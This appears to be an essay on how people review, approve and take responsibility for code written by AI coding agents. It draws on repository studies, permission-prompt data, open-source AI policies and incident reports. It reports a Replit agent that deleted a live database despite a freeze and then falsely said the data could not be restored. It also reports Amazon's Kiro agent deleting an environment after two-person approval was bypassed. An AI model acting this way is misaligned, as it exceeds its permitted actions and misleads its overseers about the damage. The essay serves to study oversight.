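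Latif and colleagues tested their 14 developers in a similar way. Partway through building a small web application with their usual AI tools, each developer had to explain, fix or change part of it. Those who had written the important code themselves, or had deliberately read it, went straight to the right file. Three others couldn't find it, and neither seniority nor job title predicted who could.

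Two developers who had typed almost none of their code could navigate it as quickly as those who had written theirs by hand. Their teams had written shared instruction files that made the agent follow the team's own structure, so the developers knew where to look. Learning the code this way takes less work than reading all of it, and a team could set up the files once for all its members. However, knowing the structure doesn't tell developers why the agent made a particular choice.

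## What repository and usage records show about review

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about half of the people who used coding agents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code. Researchers can look for signs of this review, such as comments, approvals and interruptions, in the logs that repositories and coding tools keep. Logs can reveal a lack of review, but they can also miss careful review, because someone who reads forty files, finds nothing wrong and merges them leaves nearly the same trace as someone who read none of them.

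### Pull requests without a human comment

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Among the rest, AI agents alone reviewed 59%, people alone 10%, and both reviewed 31%. Overall, a person visibly took part in reviewing 16% of the pull requests.

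Agents also wrote 72% of the 39,122 review comments. Of the comments people wrote, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check. Duma and colleagues call this steering. Another 7% were commands to other automated systems. The remaining 65% count as direct human review, a generous category that includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

The comparison with human-written pull requests in the same repositories doesn't support the conclusion that reviewers neglect AI-written code in particular, although these figures seem to suggest it. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the counts that Duma and colleagues report.

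| Pull requests in the same repositories | Written by agents (9,616) | Written by people (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| **Any recorded review** | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| **A person took part** | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| **Only people reviewed it** | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| **Direct human comments per 100 pull requests** | 43 | 74 |

People took part in reviews equally often, but they wrote about 40% fewer direct comments on the agents' work and used a larger share of their comments to steer it. Differences in the changes themselves may explain some of this gap. Duma and colleagues did not control for the size or complexity of the changes, and Li and colleagues found that agents' pull requests tend to be structurally simpler than people's.

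The comparison covers only repositories for which the dataset has both agent-written and human-written pull requests. In the others, about 74% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only 10%. So the alarming overall figure comes largely from projects where we don't know how people review human-written code. Some of these projects may have a single developer who works with an agent and has no colleague to ask for a review.

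"No recorded review" also covers silent approvals, which Duma and colleagues could not distinguish from no review at all. The log would also leave out any review a developer did on her own machine before her agent's work became a pull request. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) gives a similar warning about what it calls closed-loop AI review, in which AI both contributes the code and reviews it. The term describes only the AI activity the study could observe, and people may have reviewed the same pull requests.

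### Longer conversations about agents' code

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*. They collected 278,790 review conversations, each attached to a particular block of changed code, from 300 open-source projects. Conversations had 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed agents' code than when they reviewed other people's code.

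Both findings can be true because Duma and colleagues counted all the agents' pull requests, including those that nobody discussed, while Zhong and colleagues measured how long conversations lasted once a person had started them. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 6,519 conversations, or 2.3%, began with a person commenting on an agent's code. People could comment on a small share of agents' work and still have longer conversations about that share.

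The increase is also small. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so 11.8% more is about a fifth of a comment, and the extra comments include the agent's own replies. Extra comments can also take up a reviewer's effort without adding any checking of the code. In one conversation of 16 turns, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, then said it couldn't, and the reviewer complained that it should have mentioned this before offering.

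The content of review comments matters more for accountability than their volume. Reviewers asked for clarification, such as why the author had removed something, in 31% of their opening comments on people's code and 17% of those on agents' code. They were also nearly three times as likely to give an agent a suggestion without asking a question or explaining what was wrong (32.6% compared with 11.7%). This makes sense if an agent's explanation is worth little. But reviewers use questions to get authors to justify changes, and the developer who delegated the work could have answered them. If reviewers ask fewer questions, fewer people have to work out an answer before the merge.

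### A company that asked for twice as much

The open-source logs don't show how review changes when AI-written code increases quickly in one place. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company across 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit how much developers could use commercial AI tools.

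It got its doubling after ten months. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Monthly pull requests per active developer** | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| **Pull requests with any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **With a written comment from a human reviewer** | 39% | 21% |
| **With only a silent human approval** | About 50% | About 50% |
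| **With an automated AI review** | 19% | 84% |
| **Merged** | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because the company also had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment.

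For every 100 pull requests the company had before the target, it later had about 310, an increase the percentages don't show. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to roughly 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The volume of code seems to affect review more than who wrote it. He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review, attracted about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to finish after the first human review. As in the open-source comparison, people reviewed AI-written and human-written code about equally often, but they reviewed a smaller share of all code because there was so much more of it.

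Parasuraman and Riley would probably have called this abuse, their term for automating work without regard for the people left to supervise it. The target was for merged changes, and He and colleagues mention no matching target for review. They don't report what the managers expected to happen to reviewers, so disregard has to be inferred from the outcome. The company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers. Among pull requests that got a written human review, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase.

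The records give some evidence against a sudden collapse in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. But both measures count only problems that somebody noticed and fixed quickly. The theatre's sixty-second rule would not show up in either measure as long as the customers who lost their second order didn't complain.

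The data come from one company with generous budgets and many new repositories, and the company chose its own labels for AI-authored work. It also began approving some pull requests automatically towards the end of the period, so part of the fall in human review came from company policy rather than from reviewers losing interest.

### Approving, bypassing and interrupting

Before code reaches a pull request, a developer may have approved dozens of an agent's actions. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that rate doesn't show how many of the approved actions were dangerous. In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

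Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the check blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester caught one that the check had allowed. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the check the default, so it had an interest in the testers doing badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where deleting a folder would do them no harm, and a developer might look harder at a command that could erase her own project. But the gap is so wide that people would still do worse than the check even if they were much more careful.

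According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with approval prompts bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run unprompted, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything. By writing such a rule, a user may accept thousands of later actions in a single step, and the approval rate includes none of them.

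The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, in which more experienced Claude Code users gave the agent more autonomy but also interrupted it more often. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

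This would move experienced users across the decision-making boundary, from required approval to an optional veto. That reading is plausible, but these users may always have been more willing to delegate, since people who dislike working this way may give up long before their 750th session. An interruption also isn't necessarily a check on Claude's work. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

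Experts delegate more work per prompt to a coding agent than novices do, so heavy delegation isn't simply a sign of carelessness. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to classify who made each decision from the transcripts. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). A typical prompt from a novice at the task led to about five actions by Claude, compared with 12 for an expert. Novices had a verified success, meaning one with evidence such as passing tests or a commit, in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or above.

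A user who knows the subject can specify the work well enough to need fewer check-ins, and she may spot a bad result faster. But a language model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users may have looked more expert because their sessions went smoothly. And if the theatre's developer had asked Claude to stop double charges, this method would attribute the plan to her and the choice of sixty seconds to Claude. That choice caused the trouble, and whether it counts as planning or execution is debatable.

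### Does acceptance fall as the AI gains authority?

The first prediction was that people accept less as decision authority moves to the AI. Put side by side, the acceptance rates seem to run the other way:

| What the AI did | What counts as acceptance | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggested a change while reviewing code** (Zhong and colleagues) | The change reached the merged code | 16.6% |
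| **Suggested code to a developer** (Sabouri and colleagues) | The developer kept it | 52% |
| **Presented a plan** (Anthropic) | The user approved it | 61% |
| **Asked to run a command or edit a file** (Anthropic) | The user approved it | 97% |

The second row comes from *Trust dynamics in AI-assisted development* (Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 29 developers and observed ten. Developers often changed their minds about whether to trust a suggestion, so recording only their first decision would considerably overstate acceptance. The sample is small, but *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) reports similar behaviour, with developers treating suggestions as drafts and moving back and forth between generating code and changing it.

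The table doesn't show that people prefer AI with more authority. A developer can ignore a review suggestion without doing anything, but refusing a command stops work she asked for. People also accept 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions, so the 16.6% rate for AI reviewers probably partly reflects how useful the suggestions were. The last two rows are both level 5 on the ten-level scale, yet users refuse plans far more often than single actions.

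Pull requests allow a closer comparison because accepting one means merging it, whoever wrote the code. Li and colleagues found that popular open-source projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, which fits the prediction. At the company with the doubled target, AI-authored pull requests were merged at the same rate as the same developer's other pull requests. One possible reason is that an employee was responsible for each one, while an open-source maintainer may know nothing about the person who started the agent. But code quality could also explain both results, and neither group of researchers varied how much authority the AI had.

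The logs also leave out people who refused to use an agent. In Choudhuri and colleagues' survey, most answers left final approval to a developer. A developer who holds that view can still let an agent run every command without asking her, as long as she reviews the pull request at the end. So people may be reluctant to give up authority over the result, as the surveys suggest, even though the logs show them giving up authority over the steps. The first prediction does not hold as a rule about acceptance rates, but it may still hold for which decisions people are willing to delegate.

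### Over-reliance, or too much to read

The second prediction, that over-reliance grows with the level of automation and with apparent reliability, has more support. Anthropic's testers approved commands they should have refused, and did so more often after a long run of harmless ones. This is close to what we would expect from Bainbridge and the early flight simulations. But tiredness could have the same effect, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harmless commands.

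The experiment supports the prediction's claim about reliability better than its claim about levels, because all the testers had the same authority and nobody ran the same test on people who had only a veto. The rise in automatic approval among experienced users doesn't provide the missing evidence, since Anthropic had no independent measure of whether their trust was excessive.

The company's records look more like reviewers running out of time than like complacency, in which people check less because the machine seems to be doing fine. The typical reviewer there commented on as many pull requests as before, while the additional ones were approved without comment or got no human review. Reviewers may also have relied on the AI reviews that now covered most changes. In an extreme case reported by Li and colleagues, one developer opened 164 pull requests with agents in three days, after opening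 176 without them in the previous three years. A warning about automation bias would not help that developer's reviewers much, because they would need fewer pull requests or more colleagues to share the work.

Li and colleagues also found that people reviewed and merged Codex's pull requests faster than human-written ones, and worried that the reviews were less thorough. That may be true, but simple changes also take less time to check, and a fast merge after a good automated test can be sensible.

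### Whose name is on the merge

Every merge in a repository has a name attached, but that name doesn't establish who is accountable. For about half of the pull requests at the company, the only human review was an approval without comment. The log shows who approved the change, but not whether she understood it or whether her manager would question her or the developer who delegated the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* notes more generally that knowing whether an agent's pull request was eventually merged is not enough to understand how people reviewed it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) also notes that repository studies offer little insight into how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes.

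The logs are more useful for ruling out who is accountable for a change than for establishing who is. If no person reviewed it, only those who requested it, merged it or set up the automatic approval can answer for it. Nearly a third of pull requests at the company had no human reviewer by April 2026. These aren't all accountability gaps, because the requester may know the code very well, but they all lack the check by a second person that was supposed to happen.

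A company could find out how many gaps it has by combining its logs with the kind of questions Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked after their programming tasks. It could pick fifty merged changes at random and ask each approver what the change does, why it works that way, and who would hear about it if it failed. Fifty changes are enough to estimate, to within about 14 percentage points, the share of approvers who can answer. The approvers shouldn't know about the questions in advance, because the flight simulator experiments suggest that they would then start checking.

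## Project rules, incidents and who was held responsible

Questioning approvers after a merge would show whether they can explain the code they approved. Some open-source projects now have written rules requiring contributors who use AI to be able to explain their code before it is merged. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) found policies on AI-assisted contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred active repositories on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed such contributions, 51% required disclosure, and 74% required a human in the loop, typically someone who has reviewed and understood the code.

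A few months later, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, made a larger count. They searched the top 2,000 repositories, added 36 well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies. About 12% of the popular repositories had a policy in each count, though both searches relied on AI-related words in particular files and may have missed rules kept elsewhere. In the larger set, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI for code and 14.9% forbade it.

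Hora and colleagues take the rise from 78% to 83.3% as a sign that projects aren't becoming more restrictive. This is weak evidence, because both the sample and the categories changed. The first study counted policies that discourage AI, including one from the social network Mastodon that "generally" doesn't encourage it, while the second counted only outright bans.

### What the policies ask of people

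Of the 281 policies, 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and being able to explain the code. Only three permit full automation. Fewer than half (43.4%) make the contributor accountable for the result, and the other 56.6% don't mention accountability.

A policy can rule out an accountability gap only if it covers both who is accountable and what that person has to know. At most 43.4% of the policies can do this. At least 61 policies (22%) address both accountability and human involvement, based on the first and third most common topic combinations that Hora and colleagues report.

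How a project describes AI makes little difference to whom it holds responsible. ClickHouse, a database project, describes AI as a normal developer's tool, like a keyboard, and doesn't require contributors to disclose its use. Keras, a machine-learning library, requires disclosure and holds the human author ultimately responsible. Rust Analyzer, which helps programmers write Rust, comes closest to using the tool-agent distinction as a rule. It allows LLMs "as tools" but bans autonomous agents from opening pull requests or issues. The ban applies to submitting work, so a developer can apparently let an agent write the code as long as she understands it and opens the pull request herself.

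Some projects also have rules on how contributors credit AI. RustPython forbids the line that coding agents add to name themselves as co-authors, and requires an "Assisted-by" line instead. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, tell contributors to remove any AI co-author credit and take full ownership of every line. Neither rule affects how well contributors know the code. The Requests rule leaves a single human name on the change, but it also removes a clue that might have made a reviewer check it more carefully.

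Projects are stricter about conversation than about code:

| Activity | Forbid AI | Permit or encourage AI | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing code** | 14.9% | 83.3% | 1.8% |
| **Comments and discussions** | 27.8% | 14.6% | 57.7% |
| **Issues, bugs and security reports** | 14.6% | 16.7% | 68.7% |

Banning chatbot-written replies makes sense if maintainers use conversation to find out whether a contributor can justify her work. When she pastes a reviewer's question into a chatbot and posts the reply, the reviewer learns only what the chatbot can generate. But a ban disadvantages people who have difficulty writing in English. Directus, another database project, lets contributors use AI to draft, refine or translate what they write.

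Breaking the rules can have consequences, which Bovens's definition of accountability requires. Hora and colleagues counted measures against low-quality AI contributions, including 91 instances of closing pull requests with little or no review and 39 of banning or blocking people. Ghostty, a terminal program, keeps a public list of offenders that other projects can consult. Vitest, a testing tool, takes a gentler approach, in which maintainers label submissions that seem wholly automated and close them after three days unless a real person responds. This confirms that a person is involved, but not that they understand the change.

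Written rules don't show what people do. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that repositories with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. The policies may have caused this, but projects that care about review are also more likely to write a policy. Most of the rules are too new for anyone to know whether they will last. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, contributors created 84 in 2026, and they had revised about half of the 92 by the time of the study.

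### Who understands, signs and maintains

The Linux kernel requires contributors to add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change, certifying that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The project's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, add the sign-off and take full responsibility. An assistant that finds a bug must leave its report for a person to review and may never send anything itself.

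The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to be able to "defend everything" they submit. This rule concerns whether they understand the code, which a signature about legal rights doesn't show. Maintainers can ask a contributor for more explanation until they are satisfied that she fully understands how the code works. They may also reject, without a detailed review, any changes she can't defend. If reviewers had to read everything before rejecting it, they would do most of the extra work created by other people's carelessness.

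The guidelines apply when a tool created a meaningful part of a contribution, whether that tool is a chatbot or Coccinelle, an older program that rewrites code according to fixed patterns. They exempt spelling corrections, automatic completion of names and other trivial help. The rules would therefore work the same way if everyone called the LLM a colleague.

Enforcement depends on individual maintainers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), kernel developers agreed at a 2025 meeting that human accountability was non-negotiable. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written consensus, promised to draft the rules but not to enforce them. Each maintainer may treat an AI-assisted change like any other, demand extra tests, put it at the back of the queue or reject it.

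The Zig programming language project bans AI altogether. Its *Code of Conduct* prohibits LLM-written code and prose, as well as using LLMs to find bugs, translate or correct spelling. Loris Cro, who works for the foundation behind Zig, explains the ban in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). Zig's maintainers could often write a change themselves in less time than they spend helping a newcomer with it, but they help because some newcomers become trusted, productive contributors. A trusted contributor must have thought through everything in her pull request, and she remains responsible for it for a while after the merge, when problems may appear.

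LLMs undermined this bet on contributors. Cro describes pull requests that looked fine until follow-up discussion showed that the people submitting them were passing on an LLM's mistaken replies. Some of them had said they hadn't used AI. He accepts that a good contributor could in theory use an LLM, but thinks it irrational to bet on LLM users while plenty of other people want to contribute. The ban therefore turns away some people who could answer for their code, so that the project doesn't have to check each LLM user.

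Cro also says that critics who argue that violations of the ban can't be detected have missed its point. That is only partly convincing, because a rule that relies on honesty keeps out honest LLM users first. In his own examples, conversation exposed the dishonest ones, and the kernel's maintainers can have the same conversation without a ban.

QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, declines AI-generated contributions for a different reason. According to its *Code provenance*, it is unclear how anyone could certify the copyright status of such contributions. In May 2026, Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, proposed allowing AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Anything else would need a maintainer's agreement beforehand. He argued that AI makes a change less work to produce but no less work to review, and perhaps more, since reviewers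 can no longer assume that the author has worked through every line.

The 20-line limit keeps a change short enough that the person signing for it can usually find out what it does, which a signature alone does not ensure. Peter Maydell, replying to the proposal, was least happy about documentation, because tests can catch some mistakes in code but only people can catch mistakes in text. He added that documentation should record what the developers intended. If an agent documented the theatre's payment fix, it would probably describe the sixty-second rule accurately, and a later reader would assume that somebody had chosen the rule on purpose.

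All three projects hold a person responsible for the contribution. Cro is the most explicit about how long that responsibility lasts, since he expects contributors to deal with problems that appear after the merge. The kernel's "full responsibility" has no stated end, which may mean that it is permanent or that nobody has decided when it ends.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from typed requests. According to his posts on X, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on roughly 1,200 executives and as many companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

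Lemkin had authorised the agent to build his application and had expressly forbidden the kind of change it made. But he had declared the freeze only in a chat message, and the agent could still alter live data. He believed the agent needed his approval to act, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but it could act without asking him and tell him afterwards. Replit's engineers were best placed to prevent the deletion, because they could have blocked the agent's access to the live database while he was developing.

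Press coverage emphasized the agent's replies, in which it admitted a catastrophic failure and said it had panicked. The agent faced no consequences for what looked like accepting blame, and its false statement about restoring the data shows that its account was unreliable.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable, said it should never have been possible, and offered Lemkin a refund. He didn't dispute Lemkin's main facts. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, and worked on a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing their code. Replit sells its service partly to people who can't program, and they may not know that separate databases are normal practice. That weakens the objection that Lemkin should never have given an experimental agent access to data he cared about.

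In this case, the party that accepted responsibility had the most control over the cause. Masad also had good reason to avoid blaming Lemkin, who was a customer with a large audience.

### Kiro and the misconfigured role

Amazon described a similar incident very differently. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, let its coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. The Decoder reports that four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that service was interrupted for 13 hours.

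AWS had a rule that should have prevented this. Kiro normally needed approval from two people before deploying changes, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026). But it had inherited its operator's elevated permissions, which a configuration error had made broader than intended, so nobody had to check the deletion.

In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, "not AI". The interruption affected a single service that helps customers track their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it. The company argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

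A senior AWS employee quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* gave another explanation. Engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervention, and the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Employees also described a second incident, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. A spokesperson referred to "these brief events" in a statement to Sherwood News, but Amazon's published rebuttal calls the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false. The two statements could both be true if the second event happened elsewhere in the company, but Amazon hasn't given enough detail to establish whether it did.

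Each side had reasons to favour its version. Amazon sells Kiro, and the employees were anonymous and may have disliked the company's push for AI. Sherwood News reports an internal target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. The two explanations are at least partly compatible. The misconfigured role explains how Kiro could delete the environment, and letting it work alone explains why nobody stopped it, but neither explains why Kiro's fix was to delete the environment.

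Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but an experienced engineer might not have chosen to. If an agent is more likely to choose a drastic fix, or makes more changes per hour, giving it those permissions is riskier than giving them to an engineer.

The permissions also bear on the tool-agent distinction. Kiro had its operator's access, as a text editor would, whereas a new colleague would normally have had a separate account with narrower rights. Treating Kiro as a tool in this way made it clear whose access it was using, and may also have given it more power than anyone would have given a junior engineer.

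It is unclear which user "user error" refers to. The engineer who started Kiro may not have configured the role or known how far its access went. If so, blaming the engineer for the deletion would be close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. There is no evidence that this happened, since no public account names the engineer or reports that anyone was disciplined. Calling the deletion user error still protects the product, because it shifts the fault from Kiro to a person.

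Amazon introduced several safeguards in response, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. If one badly configured role had been the only problem, correcting it would have been enough, so the peer review requirement suggests that Amazon also saw a weakness in what one engineer could authorise alone. The company presents the change as ordinary caution.

Amazon also pointed to user error when its AI gave advice. In March 2026, four serious incidents hit the company's retail website in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links one of them to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI, and that its systems had let a "user error" by an engineering team spread further than it should have. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI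 assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it.

Amazon blamed user error both when Kiro acted and when the other agent gave advice from an old wiki, so the AI's level of authority made no visible difference to where the company placed responsibility. The deletion from the document is more troubling than the phrase. It may have corrected a mistake, but if AI-assisted changes were contributing to a pattern, it removed a reason for the people at that meeting to ask about it.

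### What European law adds

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so simply naming a responsible person is not enough.

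The EU AI Act's human oversight rules hardly affect ordinary coding. The Act's high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure, and its requirements for them take effect in stages. Using an assistant to help write a theatre's website isn't a high-risk use. If a developer uses an assistant to build a system that ranks job applicants, that system may well be high-risk, but Article 14 then concerns the people who oversee the ranking, not the colleague who reviewed the code. Making people aware of automation bias also has a limited effect. In Skitka's experiment, teaching students about it helped them reject wrong instructions but didn't help them notice what the aid had missed.

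The revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product. Someone harmed by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and a court may presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claim doesn't depend on whether a person or an LLM wrote the faulty line. This weakens the arrangement that Nissenbaum criticised, in which companies owned software but disclaimed liability for it.

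However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, or free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The theatre customer who lost her second order would get nothing, and neither would a business in Lemkin's position. The directive also makes the manufacturer pay without identifying which employee should have understood the code. That may be an advantage, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to give its reviewers enough time, and a developer can't give herself more time even if she expects to be blamed.

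### A name and the power to say no

A sign-off rule creates assigned accountability by making clear who must answer for a failure. That accountability is effective only if the person also had the knowledge and control to prevent the failure. Someone who signs off on AI-written code can fall far short of this, because people tend to understand such code less well than code they wrote unaided.

Requiring a named person to sign off on code prevents contributors from saying that the AI did it and gives reviewers someone to question before the merge. But if the person who signed had no realistic way to check the code, the rule mainly determines whom to blame.

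The same rule can therefore work in one setting and fail in another. A volunteer who wants to change the Linux kernel can hold back her patch for another month until she understands it, which only delays the change. An employee whose manager counts merged changes may have signed the same promise without being free to wait. Amazon's 80% target doesn't by itself take that freedom away from anyone, since using AI once a week leaves plenty of time to check its output.

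After the two deletions, Replit restricted what its agent could reach and Amazon required peer review, rather than relying on telling people to be more responsible. Bonzini's 20-line limit and the kernel maintainers' right to refuse unexplained work also give the named person, or her reviewer, a way to act before damage occurs. Peer review is the least certain of these measures, because a second approver who is short of time may sign off without checking the work carefully.

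A team can check its rule by asking what would have happened if the person who signed off on a change had refused. She had real control if the change would have waited until she understood it. If a colleague would have approved it that afternoon to meet the deadline, she had very little control, and holding her responsible for the failure would not fix its cause.
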